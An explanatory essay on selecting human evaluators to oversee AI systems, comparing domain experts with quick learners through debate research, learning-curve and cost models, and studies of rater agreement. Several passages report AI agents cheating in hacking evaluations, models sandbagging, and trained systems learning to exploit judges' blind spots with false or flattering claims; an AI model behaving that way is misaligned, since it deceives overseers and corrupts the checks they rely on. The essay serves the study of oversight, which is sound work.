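# Domain experts or quick learners: choosing the people who oversee AI systems

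## What do human evaluators of AI systems do, and how can they be chosen?

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to tell them whether those systems behave well. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement of an AI system's output or behaviour helps to train, test or approve that system. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage of shaping a model, from selecting training data to supervising deployed systems. They also call the cognitive and social properties of human judgement "strikingly under-examined".

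A recruiter can look for evaluators who already know the subject, or for people who learn new judging tasks quickly. The choice becomes harder as AI systems improve, because fewer people can check a system's work unaided as it gets better at subjects like chemistry or programming. Some judging tasks also have no established experts.

### What evaluators decide

One job of human evaluators is to rate answers for training. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) describes a typical case, in which people rate existing summaries of texts. Researchers use the ratings to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts the score a person would give, and then use it to train the summariser. If a rater misses an invented fact in a smoothly written summary, the reward model learns that such summaries score well, and the summariser learns to write more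 of them. This is a real risk because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. Developers have also begun to use feedback from AI systems in place of human feedback, which the paper argues makes human feedback even less reliable as a corrective.

A debate judge reads an argument between two AI systems and picks a winner. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell give an example in which one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so the judge picks Bali. In training, the verdict is the reward, so a judge who believes a false claim about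 passports trains both systems to win with false claims.

Testers look for failures before and after a model reaches the public. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs such tests, including staged hacking exercises for AI agents. A tester there may have to read the record of an agent's work and decide whether the agent solved the exercise or cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The results inform decisions about safeguards and release. A tester who mistakes cheating for success overstates what the model can do, and one who misses dangerous behaviour leaves the developer to discover it in real use.

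An auditor examines a whole system, or its developer, and reports whether it meets a stated standard. The standard might be that the model does not sandbag, or deliberately perform below its true ability in tests. In late 2025 UK AISI published the results of an auditing game, a staged audit that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. The people who decide whether to release a system read the auditor's conclusion but seldom the evidence for it, so an auditor's error can undo everyone else's careful work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes the worst case for safety research done by AI agents. It argues that much of this research has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The result could be a convincing but wrong safety assessment, followed by the unintended release of a dangerous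 system.

### Knowledge, speed of learning and judgement

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system gives safe advice about heart drugs. It could hire a cardiologist, who immediately recognises when a dose is too high. She has domain expertise, meaning knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the AI's output.

It could also hire a proofreader with no medical background. He starts out guessing, works through fifty corrected examples in an afternoon, and by evening catches most of the doses that contradict the printed guideline. His strength is trainability, which is how quickly a person's accuracy on a new judging task rises with instruction and feedback. A low score on the first morning is therefore weak evidence of low trainability.

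An evaluator can also offer judging skill, the ability to weigh arguments and evidence correctly, which may exist without domain expertise. For example, a retired magistrate who could not write a prescription herself listens to two cardiologists disagree, notices that one of them never answers the objection about kidney function, and decides in favor of the other.

One person can have all of these qualities, but there is no guarantee. The cardiologist may be a poor judge of arguments outside her speciality, or slow to adopt a rating scheme that conflicts with her habits. An employer also needs different evidence for each hire. Diplomas and years of practice are some evidence of the cardiologist's expertise. The employer must measure the proofreader's accuracy before and after instruction, and test the magistrate's judgment on disputes about subjects she does not know. Both tests require ground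 truth, an answer known to be correct independently of the evaluator.

### Overseeing systems that know more than their judges

All three fail on some AI output. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. Their common idea is to reduce a hard question to easier ones that a person can answer reliably. For instance, a rater might get help from a second AI system.

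Debate is the method that matters most for the choice of evaluators. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each rewarded only for winning, and a judge picks the winner. Irving and Askell hypothesize that when both sides play as well as possible, the argument most convincing to a human will lead to true and useful answers. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer, which may be wrong, with no opponent to object.

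A rater who evaluates a chemistry answer alone has to know chemistry. If debate works, a non-expert could judge the answer instead, by following an argument between two debaters who know chemistry until their disagreement narrows to a point that an outsider can check.

### Superjudges

In 2019, Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, asked social scientists whether people are any good at this job. They argued that many uncertainties about AI safety are uncertainties about people, and that only experiments on people can settle them. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so the two proposed having humans play the debaters. Current models can now debate, but Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that their accuracy declines after a couple of turns, whereas human debaters can go on for hours.

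Irving and Askell had already tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. One debate was about whether two classes of computing problem, P and BPP, are probably equal (roughly, whether access to random numbers makes more problems quick to solve). The judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the judge could interrupt with questions. Each debater could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia and could lie about everything else. The judge and the several people who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell warn against treating these trials as data, and two debates on different questions cannot isolate the effect of the interruptions.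 Still, better knowledge of the question, or a chance to ask about it, might have prevented the first judge's mistake.

They modelled a research programme on forecasting, where some amateurs, known as superforecasters, had predicted world events better than many professionals. They hoped that researchers could similarly "find, train, or assemble" superjudges, people whose verdicts are good enough that AI systems trained to win their approval would end up telling the truth.

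Irving and Askell remark in a side note that domain expertise may be quite different from what makes someone a good judge of debate. They cite evidence that expertise seems to reduce bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Neither finding comes from people who judged debates, so this evidence doesn't settle the question.

Experiments can address whether good judges can be told from bad ones and whether training improves them. To identify good judges, a researcher could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, those of people who had more time, or known expert opinion. The ideal filter for choosing judges would need no ground truth once in use, but researchers must first validate it against ground truth, and it can introduce its own bias by excluding certain kinds of people. For training, Irving and Askell list practice, peer review, exercises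 against bias and formal instruction in mapping arguments as candidates, without claiming to know which works.

It matters most whether a judge's skill transfers across subjects. A judge who does well on physics disputes with known answers is useful only if the skill carries over to disputes where no one knows the answer. Expertise often doesn't transfer between domains, but Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might, and they insist that this ability is distinct from knowledge. If they are right, developers could select judges on easy, checkable material and trust them on the rest. Otherwise, selecting judges this way would give developers false confidence, and they would be safer with people who know the particular subject, if such people exist.

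It is hard to check whether judges are right on the questions where debate is needed, because those questions have no known answers. If they did, developers could train a model on the answers directly. Experimenters can work around this by starting with questions whose answers they know but the judge does not, then gradually moving to harder ones. Recruiting enough experts may also be difficult. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short judgements, and few specialist fields could spare that many members.

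### The threshold conjecture

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge gives up a bias once somebody points it out, an honest debater can defeat a dishonest argument that relies on it, and the judge reaches a better verdict than they could have alone. But if a judge welcomes any statement that flatters the bias and ignores corrections, the best strategy is to flatter, and a system trained to win will learn to do so expertly. They therefore conjecture that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability.

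Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that the two authors mention in connection with teams of judges, shows such a threshold in the simpler case of majority votes on questions with two possible answers. If eleven judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. The threshold is exactly 50%, and adding judges makes the majority more accurate when each judge is above it and less accurate when each is below it. Nobody has a comparable figure for debate. The theorem assumes that the judges err independently, which fails if they share the same bias.

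Its authors call the threshold model "only intuition" and give reasons it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure might be so wide that most real judges would fall inside it, where debate would help them only a little, or unpredictably. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. And if a threshold does exist, the authors do not know whether people are above it.

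Whom to recruit depends heavily on whether the threshold is sharp, gradual, or different for each question. If it is sharp, training that lifts a judge from poor to mediocre could be useless unless it takes the judge past the threshold. If it is gradual, every improvement helps, and cheap training looks far better. A threshold that varies by question would favour domain experts for the hard cases, provided those cases require domain knowledge. The 2019 essay contains no data to show which of these is correct.

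### UK government research since 2025

The most organised attempt to take up these questions has come from UK AISI, whose Alignment Team published its research agenda in May 2025. The team was mostly interested in mathematical guarantees for debate and related methods, but found that the human judge left a gap in the argument. People may be consistently wrong about particular topics, or certain tricks may reliably mislead them. A proof that debate rewards honesty is of little use if the judge can be fooled in a predictable way. The team therefore listed the design of human judging as an open problem and invited cognitive scientists to work on it.

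UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people answer some fraction ε of questions wrongly and that no one knows which ones. It looks for debate rules under which a side can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such fraction of the questions. A reader asked how one would measure ε when many of the questions have no ground truth. This is the 2019 measurement problem again, and it affects the choice of people as much as the design of rules, because a developer who cannot estimate the error rate cannot tell whether one group of judges has a lower rate than another.

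The cognitive-science agenda came with the Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025, and UK AISI acknowledges that the agenda's questions draw on the 2019 essay. The agenda assumes that the model has more knowledge of the task than its raters. Its questions include whether training would improve if confident ratings counted for more, and whether raters should pool their answers, talk before they decide, or take longer. Another is whether non-experts can recognise a trustworthy answer by surface features such as tone or crispness, as they sometimes can with human experts. Evidence that people like fluent and confident answers too much casts some doubt on this last idea.

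Most of these proposals concern how to work with raters who have already been chosen. The main one that bears on selection is to give less weight to individuals whose confidence does not match their accuracy. On training, UK AISI raises the question of whether people can learn how much time a judgement deserves. None of the proposals directly addresses the choice between experts and quick learners, though the part about auditing comes closest. UK AISI uses "auditing" there in a narrower sense than inspecting a whole system, to mean that a person checks suspicious actions by AI agents that automated filters have flagged. This person will often not know the code under review. Nearly everything in the queue will also be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare exception. Familiarity with code would help with the first difficulty but might not help with the second.

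The first round of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* totals over £27 million for more than 60 projects across all areas of alignment research, and only part of that money is for work on human judgement. Applications have closed, and the institute thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Its researchers have also made the case to psychologists. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, proposed a workshop for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, where one of the organising questions concerns weaker agents supervising stronger ones. In their abstract on alignment as a human problem, Voudouris and colleagues name "expertise-limited verification" as one of five bottlenecks, alongside biased judgement, contested values, limited attention and the difficulty of reasoning about what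 would have happened otherwise.

Irving was chief scientist at UK AISI while it drew up the agenda, so the agenda's agreement with his 2019 essay is not independent confirmation of the essay. In June 2026 he, other members of the Alignment Team and researchers from a second group founded Resolution, a nonprofit that concentrates on theory and on automating alignment research. He still wants more debate experiments with human participants, and has complained that the studies since the early ones were too weak to detect the failures that matter.

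## When does it pay to train newcomers instead of hiring experts?

Experts usually start out more accurate than newcomers and cost more per item. Whether it pays to train newcomers instead depends on how quickly they catch up, how many items there are to judge, and what each mistake costs. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but good real-world values for most of these quantities are scarce.

### A model of learning

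Accuracy on a new judging task tends to rise quickly at first and then level off. One formula with this shape is

a(t) = m − (m − s)e^(−kt)

Here a(t) is the share of items a person judges correctly after t hours of training, s is their accuracy at the start, and m is the ceiling their accuracy approaches. The learning rate k sets how fast the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks. At k = 0.2 a person closes about 18% of that distance every hour, and at k = 0.05 about 5%. Domain expertise raises s, and trainability raises k.

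The numbers in this example are invented. The cardiologist and the proofreader who might check an AI system's advice about heart drugs both have a ceiling of 0.85, perhaps because some of the advice is too vague for anyone to classify as safe or unsafe. The cardiologist starts at 0.80 and learns slowly (k = 0.05) because she is set in her ways. The proofreader starts at 0.55, barely better than guessing, and learns faster (k = 0.2).

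The last column of the table shows how she would do on a task that is new to both of them, such as reading an AI agent's log to decide whether it solved a hacking exercise or cheated. Her medical knowledge doesn't help there, so she also starts at 0.55. His curve is the same for both tasks.

| Hours of training | Proofreader, either task | Cardiologist, heart drugs | Cardiologist, hacking logs |
|---|---|---|---|
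| 0 | 55.0% | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 74.0% | 81.1% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 80.9% | 82.0% | 66.8% |
| 20 | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.0% |
| 40 | 85.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% |

On heart drugs, the quick learner overtakes the cardiologist after about 12 hours. The curves cross when both are equally far from the ceiling, so 0.05e^(−0.05t) = 0.30e^(−0.2t), which gives t = ln 6 / 0.15 ≈ 11.9. After that he is never more than 1.3 percentage points ahead, because both are approaching the same ceiling. Two days of training make him about as good a judge as the cardiologist, so the main reason for an employer to train him is to save her fee. On the hacking logs, he leads as soon as training begins and reaches 80% after 9 hours, while she needs 36.

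The result changes if expertise also raises the ceiling. A cardiologist may recognise a dangerous combination of drugs that none of the corrected examples included. Suppose her ceiling is 0.92 and everything else stays the same. On heart drugs, he comes closest after about 15 hours, when he is still 3 points behind, and then the gap widens to 7 points. Even on the hacking logs, she would overtake him after about 33 hours. The ceiling, m, is the hardest of the three numbers to measure because it only becomes clear after long practice, whereas s can be measured with a test on the first morning.

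### How much do learning rates differ?

The invented proofreader learns four times as fast as the cardiologist, but research on students suggests that real differences are smaller. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2023 analysis by Koedinger and colleagues of 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students. Koedinger's team had found that students differ a lot in where they start but very little in how fast they improve. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, and one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. When students were ranked by learning rate instead, those at the same percentiles needed about 8 and 7 attempts. Learning rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students.

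If the same is true of judging AI output, recruiters gain little by searching for quick learners. They would do better to look for people who already perform well when they start, or to make the task easier to learn.

However, Lee and colleagues found that the result depends on which attempts are analysed. They refitted the same model to 26 of the original 27 datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. On the nine datasets that allowed it, they also fitted the model separately to short and long runs of practice. The estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% in one analysis and was several times larger in the other. One possible reason is that tutoring software often moves students on once they master a skill, so the quickest learners leave the fewest attempts to analyse.

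In the 2023 figures, a student at the 75th percentile of learning rate gained roughly a fifth more per attempt than one at the 25th. Even twice that difference would be modest. It would correspond to a k of 0.07 for the proofreader instead of 0.2, and he would need about 90 hours to overtake the cardiologist on heart drugs. Training him on the hacking logs would still make sense, because he doesn't start behind there, but his lead would be much smaller.

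It is also uncertain whether k is a stable personal trait. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments that repeatedly measured how fast people learned sequences of movements without conscious effort. Nobody was consistently a better learner than anyone else, although the same people differed reliably in processing speed and working memory. Judging an argument probably relies more on working memory than on unconscious learning, so the finding applies only loosely to evaluators. Still, it gives recruiters a reason not to assume that someone who learned one task quickly will learn the next one quickly.

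The smooth curve also describes groups better than individuals. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes research in which average performance on four tasks improved smoothly, but a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the participants. The others improved in jumps. *Refining the Law of Practice*, which analysed how practice shortens response times, found that a delayed exponential, in which improvement starts slowly, fitted most kinds of task best. A recruiter who rejects everyone still guessing after an hour may therefore lose people who would have improved sharply in the third hour.

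### The break-even rule

When an expert judges N items, the developer pays her fee and bears the cost of her mistakes. With a newcomer, the developer pays a lower fee, bears the cost of more mistakes, and also has to find and train him. Subtracting one total from the other gives a rule. Newcomers are cheaper when

N × [saving in pay per item − cost of an error × accuracy gap] > cost of screening and training

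The accuracy gap is the expert's accuracy minus the newcomer's. Multiplying this gap by the cost of an error gives the average loss per item from using the newcomer instead of the expert.

Again with invented numbers, suppose that a newcomer saves $20 per item, the accuracy gap is 0.10, and screening and training cost $2,000. If an error costs $100, the newcomer's extra errors cost $10 per item, so the developer saves a net $10 per item and recovers the $2,000 after 200 items. If an error costs $300, the extra errors cost $30 per item, so the developer loses $10 on every item. Training can pay off only if an error costs less than $200, which is the saving per item divided by the accuracy gap. The number of items needed to break even rises steeply near that limit, from 400 if an error costs $150 to 2,000 if it costs $190.

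More training can make a newcomer the cheaper choice. Compared with a cardiologist who stays at 0.80, the proofreader from the learning curve is 0.10 behind after about three and a half hours and 0.05 behind after five and a half. Suppose the two additional hours raise the cost of screening and training to $2,500. At $300 per error, his extra errors cost $15 per item instead of $30, and he becomes cheaper than the cardiologist after 500 items. An employer who stopped training him at three and a half hours would have wrongly concluded that he could never be cheaper.

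Staff turnover weakens the case for training. If half the trainees quit before doing useful work, the developer pays for two courses to get one evaluator, and training takes 400 items instead of 200 to pay for itself.

Estimates of the harm from an error are often little better than guesses. One bad rating among thousands has a small effect on a summariser in training, while an auditor's mistake can contribute to the release of a dangerous system. All else being equal, the rule therefore favours newcomers for bulk rating and experts for audits, as long as the experts are more accurate at the audit in question. Using the average harm per error can also mislead, because what matters is the harm from mistakes the proofreader makes and the cardiologist would not. The rule undervalues the proofreader if those mistakes are mostly harmless quibbles about wording, and greatly overvalues him if they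 mostly involve fatal drug interactions.

### Several newcomers for the price of one expert

A developer could also spend the saving on more judges. If the cardiologist charges $30 per item and a newcomer charges $10, three newcomers cost as much as she does. After five and a half hours of training, each newcomer is right 75% of the time. If they err independently, Condorcet's jury theorem gives the accuracy of their majority vote. All three are right with probability 0.75³, or 42.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 42.2%. The majority is therefore right 84.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the cardiologist. Five newcomers would reach 89.6% for $50.

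Shared errors can wipe out the gain from majority voting. Suppose 25 of 100 pieces of advice recommend an adult dose for a child. The training never mentioned children, so every newcomer misses all 25 and judges the other 75 correctly. Each newcomer is still 75% accurate, and a majority vote is also 75% accurate, however many newcomers vote.

In a milder version, 15 items fool everyone and each newcomer gets another 10 wrong at random. Three judges then reach 81.7% and five reach 83.8%, but no number of judges can exceed 85%. Training can create this problem, since people who learn from the same fifty examples may end up with the same blind spots. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may also share blind spots.

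Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors lowered the accuracy of a panel of nine AI models. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli used the majority answer of 100 human annotators as ground truth. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel's vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake.

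Kohli summarises the loss with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Here n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The nine models had φ = 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, the three newcomers would be worth 1.7 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

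The models in the panel date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might have less similar errors. People did better on the same material, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This comparison probably makes people look better than they are, because the human majority also defined the correct answers, so a misconception that most annotators shared would have counted as correct.

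Including models from different developers did little to help the AI panel. They shared nearly as many errors as models from the same developer, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Employers who recruit people from varied backgrounds, hoping their errors will be independent, should likewise check that they are.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

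Employers can measure evaluators' accuracy with gold items, which are test tasks with known answers. But for much of what AI systems produce, nobody has the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) faced the same problem with patient records, where observers may give conflicting answers and the true one is unavailable. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, they showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway.

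A simpler calculation shows why this is possible. In a made-up example, Ann, Ben and Cal answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, and their errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Ann and Ben agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions. Ann and Cal agree on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%.

The employer can see only these three percentages but can use them to work out each person's accuracy. Doubling each percentage and subtracting 1 gives 0.48 for Ann and Ben, 0.16 for Ann and Cal, and 0.12 for Ben and Cal. For Ann, the employer multiplies the two figures that involve her and divides by the third: 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. The square root, 0.8, is twice her accuracy minus 1, so her accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal. The employer has to assume that the three are better than chance, because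 people who were wrong 90%, 80% and 60% of the time would agree exactly as often.

Dawid and Skene's method also works for questions with more than two answers, and for people who make one kind of mistake more than another. It starts from provisional answers, such as those from a majority vote. It then estimates how often each person gives each answer when the provisional answer is, say, "unsafe", and recalculates the probable answer to every question, giving more weight to people with low estimated error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

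Dawid and Skene's method can be much more accurate than majority vote. In one simulation from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), annotators missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms, and two were worse than chance. With three annotators per item, the method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. Part of the advantage came from recognising bad annotators. The lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points in a version without those two annotators or the imbalance in errors.

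All this assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one person's response reveals nothing about another's, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption. Suppose Cal starts copying Ben, so that they always agree with each other and each agrees with Ann 74% of the time. The same calculation now estimates accuracy at 100% for Ben and Cal and 74% for Ann, so an employer who trusted these figures would let Ann go even though she is still the most accurate of the three.

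Real panels are rarely that extreme, but milder correlation also makes the method less accurate. On Kohli's main dataset it scored 70.7%, slightly worse than the majority vote's 72.0%, though on another dataset it was slightly better. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated patients who each took five medical tests, four of them related. Wrongly treating the tests as independent biased the accuracy estimates. Statistical models that allow for correlation reduced this bias with little loss of precision, so the researchers recommend them even when nobody knows whether the errors are correlated.

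Their simulations also showed substantial bias when an imperfect test served as the reference for judging the others. A similar bias can arise in hiring if an employer marks newcomers against an expert's answers as if those were the truth. If the expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a newcomer who is right 85% of the time and errs independently will match her on only 71% of them. His score would then be well below her actual accuracy, even though he is more accurate than she is.

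Some questions don't have a single true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to safety ratings and found that it treated legitimate minority disagreement as incompetence. A developer who used the method to dismiss poor raters could dismiss people with unusual but reasonable views of what is unsafe.

Most importantly, agreement cannot expose an error that everybody makes. Some gold items therefore remain necessary, however many people a developer hires.

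### When the judge's verdicts train the AI

The learning curve, the break-even rule and the voting formulas all assume that the mix of items stays the same no matter who judges them. But the mix changes during training, because the system learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly approves.

Suppose a judge is right about everything except answers that cite an invented clinical trial, which are always wrong and which she always approves. If these are 5% of the test items, her accuracy is 95%. Inventing a trial may be easier for an AI system than finding the right answer, so training it to win her approval could raise their share to 60%. Her accuracy would then be 40%, even though she judges the same way as before.

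Another judge might score 85% on the same test but make mistakes that follow no pattern. Because he doesn't reliably approve any one type of wrong answer, the AI system has much less to exploit during its training, and he may be the safer choice despite his lower score. The accuracy gap an employer measures before the system is trained can therefore shrink or even reverse by the end. To guard against this, the employer would have to test candidates on answers designed to fool them as well as on ordinary ones, and repeat the test as the system changes.

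## What does domain expertise add when people check AI output?

In the learning-curve example, the cardiologist began 25 percentage points ahead of the proofreader on heart drugs. Gaps that large occur between real experts and outsiders on hard questions with known answers. They are harder to find when people judge texts or reports that have no answer key, partly because researchers can then measure only how often judges agree.

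### Experts against outsiders

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built *GPQA*, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in each subject wrote the questions and earned bonuses if other specialists could answer them and outsiders could not. The outsiders had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields. They could search the web but not use AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. They chose the right answer from four options 34% of the time, compared with 65% for specialists in the subject.

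Random guessing would score 25%. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. Research skills and half an hour online therefore replaced little of the specialists' knowledge. The gap is probably wider than on everyday questions, because the bonuses rewarded writers for creating it. Even leaving out clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards, the specialists scored only 74%.

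AI models have since overtaken the specialists. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, slightly above the outsiders. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports about 60% for GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models. In November 2025 Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions that specialists mostly answered correctly and outsiders mostly got wrong. That selection makes the figure hard to compare with the specialists' 65%, but when a specialist and a current model disagree on such a question, the specialist is now probably wrong.

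People taking GPQA produce answers, whereas an evaluator usually judges an existing one. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) studied judging directly in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had professional translators read human and machine translations in context and mark each error by type and severity. The machine translations came from leading systems in a 2020 competition, and the language pairs were English to German and Chinese to English. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, which the crowd workers underrated. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

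Marking errors requires closer reading than giving a score, so the method could explain part of the difference. However, professionals who only gave scores produced a ranking close to the error-based one, which suggests that the choice of people mattered too. The study had no answer key to prove the professionals right, and translators may favour the conventions of their own trade. The translation systems are long out of date, but the study is still a warning against using crowd workers to compare outputs that are all fairly good.

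### When judges can only be compared with each other

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about fiscal policy. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science or public policy, compared their own labels with those of 165 crowd workers and 13 AI models for the same texts. All the annotators followed the same codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels.

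Five political scientists with doctorates and relevant expertise also labelled texts for two of the studies, one on fiscal policy and one on climate change as a security issue. Each expert labelled 20 texts, half from those on which the AI models agreed most and half from those on which they agreed least. The table shows how often two people gave the same label.

| People compared | Texts on which AI models agreed | Texts on which AI models disagreed |
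|---|---|---|
| Two subject experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |
| A subject expert and a doctoral student | 90% | 56% |
| A subject expert and a crowd worker | 68% | 66% |

The experts and the students were nearly interchangeable on the clear texts. On the contested ones, the experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, so their expertise in the subject did not settle the cases that divided everyone else.

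Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. On contested texts, the crowd workers agreed with each other more often than the experts did, but that doesn't mean they judged better, since people with the same blind spot also agree. If each contested text had one correct label and the experts erred independently, 60% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 72% of the time. But Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have no single correct label, in which case nobody can label them accurately.

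The comparison is small, and the doctoral students were unusual non-experts because they had relevant training, had prepared the codebooks and had a strong interest in doing the work carefully. Their results suggest that careful, educated people can apply written rules about as consistently as specialists. The crowd workers differed from the students in training and motivation, so the study cannot show which of the two an employer should pay for.

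Clearer rules may improve labelling more than better-qualified raters would. On one of the other tasks, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Agreement among the three rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the texts a second time, or from having written the new rules themselves.

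### Near experts and deep experts

Codebooks help less with technical material, where no set of rules can list every fact that matters. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied long AI-written reports that answer computer science research questions. Their five annotators all had advanced degrees. Four of them first acted as "near experts", judging reports on 20 existing questions in or near their own fields. All five then acted as "deep experts", judging reports on 25 questions they had written about subjects they knew intimately. The annotators flagged irrelevant paragraphs, assessed whether each report covered what it should, and checked its citations. An AI judge scored the same reports.

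In pairwise comparisons of reports, the AI judge's overall verdict agreed with the near experts 67% of the time and with the deep experts 59% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge can imitate a general researcher better than it can imitate a true specialist. If so, a developer who already uses an AI judge learns more from adding deep experts than from adding near ones.

The evidence for this is weak. The two conditions used different questions, and the researchers had to replace one of the AI systems between them. On relevance alone, the AI judge agreed more often with the deep experts, at 55% compared with 43%. Lower agreement could also mean that deep experts apply more personal standards, not that they notice more errors. Without ground truth, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

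In a follow-up, the annotators reviewed 151 cases where the AI judge disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant, with the AI's reasons where available. They could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. In both conditions they kept their own answer only about 15% to 17% of the time. The near experts switched to the AI's answer more often, while the deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

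Some of those switches were probably good decisions, since a near expert can learn from a sound explanation. A wrong explanation might also have persuaded the near experts, but the study did not test this. Deference among near experts matters because most hired specialists will be near experts for much of their work. For example, a cardiologist who reviews medical advice will soon get a question about kidneys.

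Experts also disagree about what makes a good report. In a larger part of the study, two annotators independently compared reports on each of 200 questions, and they agreed on 55% of pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. Some cared most about citations and others about relevance or coverage. Hiring more experts would not remove this disagreement unless the developer first decided which qualities should count.

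Experts may not be the best people to write the standard either. The annotators ranked lists of points that a good answer should cover. Lists that an AI system had assembled from several candidate answers won 70% of their comparisons, and lists written by people won 28%.

### Non-experts with an AI's answer in front of them

People who know little about a subject are at greater risk of deferring to the AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people chose between two answers after seeing or requesting an AI system's opinion. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

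In the usual form of consultancy, researchers make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues let the AI give its own answer, which was correct on 75% of the questions. Someone who accepted every answer would therefore score 75%, so an evaluator adds accuracy only by scoring higher. This setup is closer to ordinary use, where evaluators often know a generally reliable system's answer before they start checking.

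In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer unaided, then questioned a 2023 OpenAI chatbot and gave a final probability. The instructions suggested ways to catch errors, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the chatbot.

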